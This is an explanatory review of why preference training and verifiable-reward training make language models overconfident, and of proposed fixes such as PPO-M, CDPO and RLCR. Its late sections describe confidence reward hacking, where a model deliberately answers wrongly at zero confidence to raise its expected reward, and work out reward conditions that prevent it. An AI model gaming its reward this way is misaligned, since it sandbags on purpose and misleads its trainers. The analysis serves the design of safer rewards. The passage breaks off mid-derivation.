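# Do fixes for overconfidence carry over between preference training and verifiable-reward training of language models?

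## How preference training and verifiable-reward training make models overconfident

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to imitate a large body of text, then train it further to make its answers more useful and more often correct. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a person, another model or a program scores the model's responses and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. One side effect is overconfidence, where the model states, or implies through its token probabilities, a higher chance of being right than it has.

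Developers seldom publish figures on whether their models' confidence matches their accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such figures. Much of the public evidence on how training changes confidence therefore comes from experiments on small open models with roughly four to eight billion parameters.

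### The two kinds of training

Preference training uses judgments of which response is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a model already fine-tuned on example answers. People, or a model standing in for them, compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives a single score to a response to a prompt. The reward model's loss on each pair is −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where R is the score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. Developers commonly add a KL anchor, a penalty that grows as the model's output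 distribution moves away from the starting model's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The ratio of a response's new probability to its old one acts as an implicit reward, so researchers can test a DPO model for the same biases as an ordinary reward model.

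Verifiable-reward training, or RLVR, replaces the judge with a program. The model answers a question that has a checkable solution, such as a math problem or a coding task with unit tests, and the program usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses are correct. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The algorithm raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the rest. A correct response that ends with "I am 95% sure" gets the same +0.58 as one that ends with "I am 40%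 sure".

### What confidence means and how researchers measure it

Verbalized confidence is a probability or rating that the model writes out with its answer. Token confidence is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to its output tokens, for instance by multiplying them across the response or by comparing those of the options in a multiple-choice question. One can be well calibrated when the other is not, so a result about one doesn't show what happened to the other. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's token probabilities. But when they asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state a probability, the stated figures were typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling the same models repeatedly, often cutting expected calibration error by about half.

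A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If a model claims 90% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right, it is overconfident on those answers.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into confidence bins and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. All ten answers sit in one bin, so ECE is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3.
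- The Brier score is the squared difference between confidence and outcome, averaged over answers, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Six answers contribute 0.01 each and four contribute 0.81 each, which gives 0.33.
- AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Every answer has the same confidence here, so AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

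Changing the stated numbers, with the same six answers correct, moves the three measures in different directions:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten answers | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six correct, 80% on the four wrong | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

A model can reach an ECE of zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. It can also reach a perfect AUROC while stating 80% confidence in every wrong answer, as long as it states higher confidence in every correct one. The Brier score penalizes both faults. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, the expected Brier score is 0.6(1 − q)²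 + 0.4q², where q is the stated confidence, and this is lowest at q = 0.6.

Another weakness of ECE is that it can fall during training just because accuracy rises. If a model always gives 95% confidence and its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, ECE falls from 0.45 to 0.35, even though the model's confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This affects how to interpret several of the results below.

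### Reward models give higher scores to stated confidence

The reward model causes part of the overconfidence that comes from preference training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) first compared two fine-tuned models with their counterparts after PPO or DPO. All four models answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The preference-trained models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, while the fine-tuned models' ratings were spread across it.

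To find out why, the researchers turned to RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating, then appended a random one to each response: a whole number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. The number carried no information about the response above it. They scored the results with ArmoRM, a reward model of the kind that PPO uses, and with the implicit reward of Tulu-2-DPO-7B, in four modes:

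- **Answer only.** The original pairs, with no ratings. Both models usually gave the chosen response the higher score.
- **Confidence reversed.** The chosen response carried a low rating and the rejected response a high one. The number of rejected responses that came out ahead rose substantially.
- **Chosen with confidence.** Two copies of the same chosen response, one rated high and one low. The high-confidence copy consistently scored better.
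- **Rejected with confidence.** Two copies of the same rejected response. Again the high-confidence copy scored better.

The copies differ only in the stated confidence rating, so length, tone and correctness cannot explain the difference in reward. Rewarding high confidence is defensible for a chosen response but wrong for a rejected one, although a response can be rejected for reasons other than being false. Leng and colleagues found this tendency to favor high confidence, in varying degrees, in every reward model they tested. It weakened but did not disappear when they removed the instruction asking for a rating, so the instruction accounts for some of the effect.

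One of the paper's control runs bears on whether the reward model's bias reaches the language model. The researchers kept the ordinary reward model but added a request for a confidence rating to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. When Llama3-8B answered CommonsenseQA directly, its ECE was 0.22 after this run, against 0.17 after PPO without the request, and its AUROC was 0.51 against 0.58. Accuracy was slightly higher with the request, so a loss of ability does not explain the worse scores. On Mistral-7B, adding the request did not change ECE. PPO without the request lowered Llama3-8B's ECE on this test from 0.21 to 0.17 as accuracy rose. The bias seems to do most harm when training prompts elicit confidence statements for the reward model to score.

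The tendency persists in reward models newer than those of 2024. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the leader of the RewardBench2 ranking at the time. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer dropped by 22.6% on average. The researchers also appended "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels to answers and measured how well the label each model scored highest correlated with correctness. The correlation ranged from roughly zero to 0.35, which is weak at best.

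Overconfidence from preference training probably originates in the preference data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that human raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A reward model that fits such ratings well will reproduce the raters' bias, and more data of the same kind would not remove it.

### A verifier's reward does not depend on confidence

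Verifiable-reward training makes models overconfident because its reward ignores confidence, not because it favors assertive prose. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a 1-or-0 reward treats a well-founded correct answer the same as a lucky guess, and an admission of ignorance the same as an error. Guessing therefore never scores worse than declining to answer. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing right, guessing earns 0.1 on average and declining earns 0.

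This explains why models guess, but not why their confidence should rise. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a short proof of that in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Expected reward on a question is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses. If the objective has no term to keep the output varied, the model can maximize that total by putting all its probability on a single correct response. They state that every optimal solution has this form, but a model that divides all its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. The argument does show that the reward doesn't penalize concentrating probability on one correct response.

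Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that PPO and GRPO make models overconfident by repeatedly raising the probability of any output with even a slight advantage, until the model is nearly certain of it. Supervised fine-tuning differs because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. High confidence in correct answers would be harmless on its own, but a model trained with PPO or GRPO also becomes highly confident on questions it gets wrong.

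Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended thinking mode off, by GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model ended up almost equally confident in all its answers. To keep rising accuracy from hiding the overconfidence, they reported positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. For token confidence, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, and from 0.431 to 0.505 on AIME24, a set of hard competition problems.

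Other figures from the same run complicate the picture:

| Measure, averaged over five benchmarks | Token confidence, before → after GRPO | Verbalized confidence, before → after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% → 60.4% | 46.4% → 57.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.435 → 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.426 → 0.363 |
| AUROC | 0.796 → 0.749 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

ECE improved for both kinds of confidence, but a large gain in accuracy would produce that improvement by itself. The overconfidence error worsened only for token confidence. After training, the reported overconfidence error is 0.362 and ECE is 0.248, which is inconsistent with the paper's formula, because the overconfidence error sums a subset of the terms in ECE and so cannot exceed it. The researchers may have averaged over only the overconfident answers. The direction of the change is therefore more certain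 than its exact size. AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence, and after training, verbalized confidence was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues saw a more extreme version with stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a 1-or-0 reward on a modified HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the needed paragraphs removed. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. After training, ECE and the Brier score both matched the error rate to two decimals in both settings, and AUROC was 0.50. A model that claimed 100% confidence on every question would produce the same values. ECE therefore probably fell on HotpotQA only because the model made fewer errors.

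Besides the 1-or-0 reward, the training algorithm may cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of gene-perturbation experiments and rewarded it with the log-likelihood of what happened, which is a proper scoring rule. GRPO still produced badly overconfident forecasts, with an ECE of 0.29. The ECE was 0.04 or lower with PPO, with a related algorithm called RLOO, and with GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation. The division gives different weights to the two possible outcomes. Once the model's forecasts gather above 50%, it shrinks the penalty for being confidently wrong, which pushes the forecasts higher still. Some of the overconfidence that researchers attribute to verifiable rewards may therefore come from this division.

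Some models are already overconfident before GRPO. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports models whose confidence was clustered near 1 both before and after GRPO, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered ECE to around 7% on CommonsenseQA.

### One shared cause and one separate cause

In preference training, a typical reward model scores a response higher when it claims high confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. A fix has to remove this bias. In verifiable-reward training, the verifier gives the same reward whatever confidence the response states, so a fix has to add a signal that rewards accurate confidence.

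Both kinds of training sharpen a model's output probabilities. Xie and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with GRPO and with DPO, and token confidence was sharpened under both. They attribute the DPO result to its loss, which depends only on how much the chosen response's probability has risen relative to the rejected one's, compared with the starting model, and so does not tie absolute probabilities to real frequencies. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO also sharpened outputs when the reward came from a preference model instead of a verifier. With rewards from ArmoRM, one of the two reward models in Leng and colleagues' main RewardBench experiment, the output distribution became more concentrated than that of the fine-tuned starting model.

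A fix for overconfidence that works in one kind of training may not work in the other. Correcting a reward model's bias toward confident responses doesn't help when a program scores each answer 1 or 0, because there is no such bias to correct. Rewarding accurate confidence requires knowing whether the answer was correct, but a preference label only records that one response was better than another. A fix that makes a model's stated confidence accurate could also leave its token probabilities as concentrated as before.

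Researchers have proposed three approaches to fixing overconfidence. Leng and colleagues correct the preference signal, either by retraining the reward model to score confidence according to the quality of the response (PPO-M) or by adjusting the reward model's scores during training (PPO-C). Damani and colleagues reward accurate confidence directly by adding a Brier-score term to the reward for correctness. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when they share one training signal, so their method, DCPO, trains the answer and the stated confidence separately.

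## The case for correcting the reward model and the preference data

If reward models give higher scores to confident responses, the obvious fix is to change the reward models. The main advantage of this approach is that it needs no answer key. Most of what people ask of a language model, such as drafting a letter or explaining how to clean a car, has no single correct answer that a program could check, but preference pairs exist for such requests. Leng and colleagues use the labels on those pairs as a substitute for correctness, so a model should sound confident in the kind of response that judges choose and doubtful about the kind they reject.

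A corrected reward model is also useful outside reinforcement learning. Fein and colleagues point out that developers use reward models to pick the best of several sampled responses and to filter training data, and a bias toward confident wording distorts both.

### Retraining the reward model: PPO-M

PPO-M starts from a reward model that already ranks responses well and from an ordinary preference pair. The researchers add an instruction asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then write out the two responses in four versions:

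- the chosen response with a high rating
- the chosen response with a low rating
- the rejected response with a high rating
- the rejected response with a low rating

As in their earlier RewardBench experiment, the ratings are random numbers within a high or a low band. The retraining loss for the pair is

−log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)).

The first term falls as the reward model comes to favor the high rating on the chosen response, and the second falls as it comes to favor the low rating on the rejected response. Neither term compares the two responses, so PPO-M relies on the reward model's earlier training for that comparison.

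The training pairs came from twelve public preference datasets, with about 2,500 pairs from each. Where a dataset included quality scores, Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap between the two responses' scores. They had found that in one mathematics dataset, responses with similar scores often reached the same answer by different methods. Training on those pairs would have wrongly taught the reward model to favor low confidence for one of two correct solutions. Preference labels can therefore replace an answer key only when one response is clearly better than the other.

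After retraining, the Llama3 reward model ranked unmodified pairs about as well as before. It now favored the low confidence rating on rejected responses. On chosen responses, its preference for the high rating weakened, although the loss was meant to preserve it. The correction seems to have worked partly by lowering the reward for high confidence in general.

### Adjusting the reward during training: PPO-C

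PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the training algorithm uses its scores:

1. The language model answers a prompt and rates its confidence, which the algorithm rescales to a number s between 0 and 1.
2. The algorithm removes the rating, and the reward model scores the bare answer. Call this score r.
3. The algorithm compares r with m, a running mean of past scores. After each batch, m moves a tenth of the way toward the batch's average.
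4. The final reward is r + w × (r − m) × (s − 0.5), with w set to 2.

Suppose the running mean is 1.0 and an answer scores 1.5. With 90% confidence its final reward is 1.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.9, and with 20% confidence it is 1.2. For an answer that scores 0.5, lower confidence earns more, with a final reward of 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%. The reward model's input excludes the confidence rating, so the model's bias toward high ratings cannot affect the score. In the formula, r could also be a verifier's 1 or 0 instead of a reward model's score.

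When Leng and colleagues froze the running mean m at its initial value, Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.23, compared with 0.05 when m was updated as usual. This is probably because scores rise during training, so most answers end up scoring above a frozen baseline and high confidence is rewarded on nearly all of them.

Increasing the weight w improves calibration but reduces general quality. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 cut ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.16 to 0.05, but it also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, from 8.03 to 7.87 out of 10.

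### Confidence came down, but sorting barely improved

Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with six datasets: GSM8K (grade-school math problems), CommonsenseQA, SciQ (science exam questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Object Counting, and a set of professional exams in law, medicine, accounting and teaching. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step.

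The paper's headline result is for PPO-M on GSM8K, with Llama3-8B reasoning before it answers. ECE was 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than in the control run, which kept the ordinary reward model and added confidence requests to the training prompts. The improvements over plain PPO were slightly larger, at 6.57 and 3.11 points. Some of the drop in ECE came from the rise in accuracy. If the model was overconfident in every bin, ECE equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence was about 99.8% in the control run and 96.1% after PPO-M. On that assumption, lower confidence accounts for 3.7 of the 6.44 points and better accuracy for the rest.

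The direct-answer results for Llama3-8B are typical of the two PPO methods:

| Dataset | ECE: PPO | ECE: PPO-M | ECE: PPO-C | AUROC: PPO | AUROC: PPO-M | AUROC: PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| SciQ | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
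| Object Counting | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Professional exams | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

ECE fell on every dataset. It stayed very high on GSM8K, where the model solves only about one problem in nine without reasoning but its confidence ratings are still near the maximum. AUROC moved in both directions and mostly stayed between 0.5 and 0.6, so the ratings are of little help in deciding which answers to trust. Counting both prompting methods, PPO-M gave Llama3-8B a lower ECE than plain PPO in eleven of twelve comparisons but a higher AUROC in only five. The paper describes both measures as consistently better, but its results support that only for ECE.

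The correction had little effect on performance elsewhere. On MT-Bench, PPO-M scored 8.05 and plain PPO scored 8.00. On Arena-Hard, a harder test of the same kind, PPO-M scored 14.1 and plain PPO scored 14.6.

The confidence ratings moved only slightly. On TruthfulQA, the PPO model put most of its probability on a rating of 10, and the PPO-M model on 9. Giving a rating of 9 instead of 10 brings ECE close to zero on SciQ, where about 90% of answers are correct. It lowers ECE much less on a dataset where half the answers are wrong, and it doesn't change AUROC.

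### Why the PPO-M loss gives a direction and not a level

The form of the PPO-M loss helps explain this pattern. The derivation below, which is not from the paper, assumes that the reward model fully fits its training data and that judges prefer a given kind of response with a constant probability p.

Let g be the reward model's score for the response with a high rating minus its score for the same response with a low rating. When judges choose the response, the loss is −log σ(g). When they reject it, the loss is −log σ(−g). The expected loss is therefore

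−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

The slope of this expression with respect to g is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p. Solving for g gives

g = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is the log-odds of p. The gap is about 2.9 for a response that judges prefer 95% of the time, 0.4 at 60%, zero at 50%, and −2.2 at 10%.

The reward model thus learns sensible, graded scores. But a high rating earns more than a low one whenever p is above 0.5, so a language model maximizes its score by stating high confidence in both the 60% response and the 95% response. The loss also gives the model no reason to rate one response 7 and another 10, because the ratings within each band are random. Ratings from 4 to 6 never appear in the retraining data.

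A KL penalty with coefficient β could in principle restore some gradation in the ratings. With the answer held fixed, the optimal policy multiplies its starting odds of a high rating over a low one by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). At β = 1, a model that started with even odds would state high confidence with probability p. But Leng and colleagues started β at 0.05 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for Llama3-8B. At 0.05, a response with p = 0.6 has its odds multiplied by about 3,300. They trained once on each of 20,480 prompts, so their models probably stopped well short of that optimum. More training would push the ratings toward the extremes rather than toward the true probabilities.

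PPO-C has the same weakness in a simpler form. For a given answer, the final reward is linear in the confidence s, so the best confidence is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the answer's expected score is below or above the running mean. With w = 2, the final reward at zero confidence equals the running mean, however bad the answer is. A model can therefore avoid any penalty for a poor answer by reporting zero confidence, although a good answer with full confidence still earns more.

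Even a perfect fit to p would leave one problem, because p is the probability that judges prefer a response, not the probability that it is true. If judges usually compared a correct but curt answer with fuller correct ones, its p would be low, and the reward model would learn to reward low confidence in it.

### Training on the preference pairs directly: CDPO

CDPO applies the same idea to DPO. It adds the two PPO-M terms, scaled by a weight, to the ordinary DPO loss on the pair. In those terms, DPO's implicit reward replaces the reward model's score. The ordinary loss is meant to preserve the model's ability to distinguish the better response from the worse one.

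Leng and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B model that had already been through DPO. As a control, they gave a copy of it more ordinary DPO on the same new pairs, without the confidence ratings. These are the results with step-by-step reasoning:

| Dataset | ECE: DPO | ECE: more DPO | ECE: CDPO | AUROC: DPO | AUROC: more DPO | AUROC: CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
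| SciQ | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Object Counting | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Professional exams | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The CDPO results are the best evidence for the preference-side view. AUROC reached 0.72 on GSM8K and 0.76 on SciQ, well above what either PPO method achieved in the Llama3-8B runs. But in the control run, more ordinary DPO on well-separated pairs produced about four-fifths of the improvement in ECE on CommonsenseQA, and it beat CDPO on SciQ. The paper also says CDPO cut ECE by more than half on the professional exams, but its figures show a cut of about 40%.

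CDPO may sort answers better than PPO-M because every pair it trains on includes low ratings. PPO can only reinforce ratings that the model itself produces, and a model that nearly always gives a 9 or 10 rarely produces low ones. Leng and colleagues found that CDPO spread the ratings over more of the scale than PPO-M did, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Accuracy held up on Mistral-7B. On Llama3-8B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 57.7% to 52.8%, but it also fell to 53.9% in the control run, so most of the loss came from the new pairs rather than the confidence terms.

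### Removing the bias from a finished reward model

A reward model can also be corrected without retraining, by editing its internal activations, as Fein and colleagues do. All five of their reward models penalized hedging. Four are recent and rank near the top of RewardBench2 (the fifth dates from 2023), so newer preference data alone had not solved the problem.

Their method rests on the idea that a network represents some concepts as directions in the space of its activations. They take pairs of answers that differ only in whether they begin with a hedge, and record the reward model's final-layer activation for each. The average activation for hedged answers minus the average for direct ones gives a vector, which they scale to length 1 and call a probe. If h is the activation for a new response and v is the probe, the corrected activation is

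h − α(v · h)v,

where α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 1 the component along v disappears completely. The reward model then computes its score from what is left, and its weights stay as they were.

The edit reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The edited models still preferred direct answers on questions where the reward model ranked the plain answers correctly, and preferred hedged answers where it ranked them wrongly. The reward models apparently already contained some information about their own reliability, which the general penalty on hedging had hidden. However, the language model being trained may be more or less reliable than the reward model.

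Explicit confidence labels proved harder to correct. Fein and colleagues built a probe for each of their three confidence labels, removed all three directions, and again measured how well each model's preferred label correlated with correctness:

| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

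Fully removing the direction that carried the bias doubled the correlation for one model but eliminated most of it for the other two, which are based on Llama. In those two, the direction evidently also carried real information about correctness. Choosing how much of the direction to remove for a given model still requires a small set of questions with known answers.

Fein and colleagues did not train any language model with the corrected reward models, so the effect on a model's own stated confidence is unknown. Removing the bias can at most make a reward model indifferent to confidence, as a verifier is. PPO-M goes further by adding a preference for low confidence on bad responses.

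### Token confidence

All of the methods so far act on confidence that a model states in words. *CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) instead addresses token confidence. Absolute probabilities can drift under DPO, so *CATTO* adds a term to the DPO loss that acts on them directly.

For each token, let c be the probability of the model's top choice. Let z be σ(probability of the correct token − probability of its strongest rival), a smooth stand-in for whether the model has the token right. The added loss is the average over tokens of

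z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c.

This loss rewards high probability where the model favors the correct token and low probability where it favors another. The researchers apply it to the chosen response, and to the rejected response with z replaced by 1 − z.

They justify the term by proving that the expected absolute gap between confidence and correctness is at least as large as ECE, so reducing the gap also limits ECE. The bound is valid, but absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected absolute error at confidence c is 0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c, or 0.7 − 0.4c. This error is 0.42 at the calibrated confidence of 70% and 0.30 at 100%. Like the PPO-M loss, the term indicates which way confidence should move but not where it should stop.

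Parikh and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3 4B on five classification and multiple-choice datasets. Compared with ordinary DPO, it lowered ECE on all five, by between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points, and changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +3.2 points. When they trained on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and tested on the other datasets, ECE fell by 1.5 to 10.4 points. When they picked the most confident of eight sampled answers, accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, was 82.8% with the added term and 68.5% with DPO alone.

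These results are limited evidence about preference training for two reasons. First, DPO had done little harm to calibration. Its ECE was between 2.3 points lower and 1.6 points higher than that of the fine-tuned starting model, so the added term mostly repaired overconfidence that predated preference training. ECE also remained between 15% and 26% afterward. Second, every dataset came with known correct labels. The term can only be computed when the correct token is known, so using it gives up the main advantage of the preference-side approach. Parikh and colleagues leave open-ended text, where no such label exists, to future work.

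Parikh and colleagues compare their method with regularized calibration-aware fine-tuning (RCFT), which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2025. RCFT leaves preference training unchanged and adds a supervised phase afterward. Parikh and colleagues describe this phase as alternating between estimating how often the model is correct at each level of confidence and retraining the model to match. In their tests, RCFT used 18 to 39 times as much compute as DPO. It cut ECE from 19.4% to 15.3% on RewardBench2, almost as much as their own method did, but by only about one percentage point on CommonsenseQA. When the model was trained on MMLU and tested on SNLI, RCFT raised ECE from 17.7% to 30.6%. These figures come from a competing group's implementation, and RCFT's designers might have tuned it better.

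*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), whose first author is a different Xiao, has a similar name but uses "calibrated" to mean that DPO's implicit rewards have the same scale as the true rewards. It is meant to stop DPO from lowering the probability of the chosen response, which can happen as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. It adds two squared penalties, which pull the log of the chosen response's probability ratio toward 1/(2β) and that of the rejected response toward −1/(2β), where β is DPO's scaling coefficient. With β = 0.1, the first target is 5, which would make the chosen response about 150 times as probable as it was under the starting model. That target is the same for every pair, however likely the response is to be correct. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues distinguish matching reward scales from matching confidence to correctness, so Cal-DPO's gains on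 reasoning benchmarks are not evidence about overconfidence.

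## The case for rewarding accurate confidence with a scoring rule

PPO-M and CDPO push a model's stated confidence up on good responses and down on bad ones, but they don't set a level at which it should stop, as a proper scoring rule does. In verifiable-reward training, the verifier already checks whether each answer is correct, so scoring the model's stated probability needs no new labels. With a suitable scoring rule added to the reward, the model's expected reward is highest when it gives its best answer and states the true chance that the answer is right.

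### Proper scoring rules

Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score, or log loss, is a proper scoring rule. For a stated probability q that an answer is correct, the penalty is −ln q if the answer is correct and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. The expected penalty is lowest when q is the true probability.

The Brier score and log loss differ most in how they penalize confident errors. A wrong answer at 99% confidence receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under log loss. At 99.99%, the Brier penalty is still below 1, but the log penalty doubles to 9.2, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. This difference matters when the penalty is combined with correctness in a single reward.

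### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is the usual correctness point minus the Brier score:

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct
- −q² if the answer is wrong

With the scoring rule, a correct answer gets a reward of about 1.00 at 95% confidence and 0.64 at 40%, whereas a 1-or-0 reward would give it 1 at either confidence level. A wrong answer gets −0.90 at 95% and −0.16 at 40%.

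Suppose the answer has probability p of being correct. The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Both parts of the theorem that Damani and colleagues prove follow from the last form. Misstating the probability lowers the expected reward by the square of the error, so the best confidence is q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so a model choosing between two answers does best by giving the one more likely to be right.

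RLCR always rewards greater accuracy, but compared with the ordinary 1-or-0 reward, it rewards improvement less on questions the model usually gets wrong and more on questions it usually gets right. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 20% adds 0.10 to the expected 1-or-0 reward but only 0.03 to the expected RLCR reward. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.10 to the first and 0.17 to the second.

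### How a proper scoring rule can reward wrong answers

Many other combinations of correctness and a proper score look just as reasonable and go badly wrong. Take a question on which the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and suppose the model states 30%. Its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) = 0.21. The expected reward depends on what the developer subtracts from the correctness point:

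- one Brier score, as in RLCR: 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09
- two Brier scores: 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12
- log loss: 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31

The model could instead write something certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence. It would earn no correctness point but receive no penalty, because 0% is the right confidence for that answer. Its reward would therefore be 0 under all three schemes. An honest attempt would score above 0 under RLCR and below 0 under the other two.

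The same calculation at other levels of ability shows how far the problem extends:

| Chance that the best answer is correct | RLCR | Two Brier scores | Log loss | Brier score with no correctness point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

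Wherever an entry is negative, the model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. With a doubled Brier score, this happens when its chance of being correct is below 50%, and with log loss, below about 65%. If the reward has no point for correctness, it happens on every question the model isn't certain about.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this behavior confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. If a few sampled responses to a hard question give "Unknown" with 0% confidence, they score above the group's average, and the training algorithm makes such responses more likely, so the behavior can develop without the model planning it.

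### Conditions for a reward that cannot be hacked this way

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe. They write f(c) for the reward of a correct answer at confidence c and g(c) for the reward of a wrong one. The expected reward is pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c), and for honest confidence to be optimal its slope in c must be zero at c = p. That ties the slopes of the two functions together. There must be a single function h with

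f′(c) = (c − 1)h(c) and g′(c) = c·h(c).

The slope of the expected reward is then (c − p)h(c). If h is negative everywhere, the expected reward rises until c reaches p and falls afterward.

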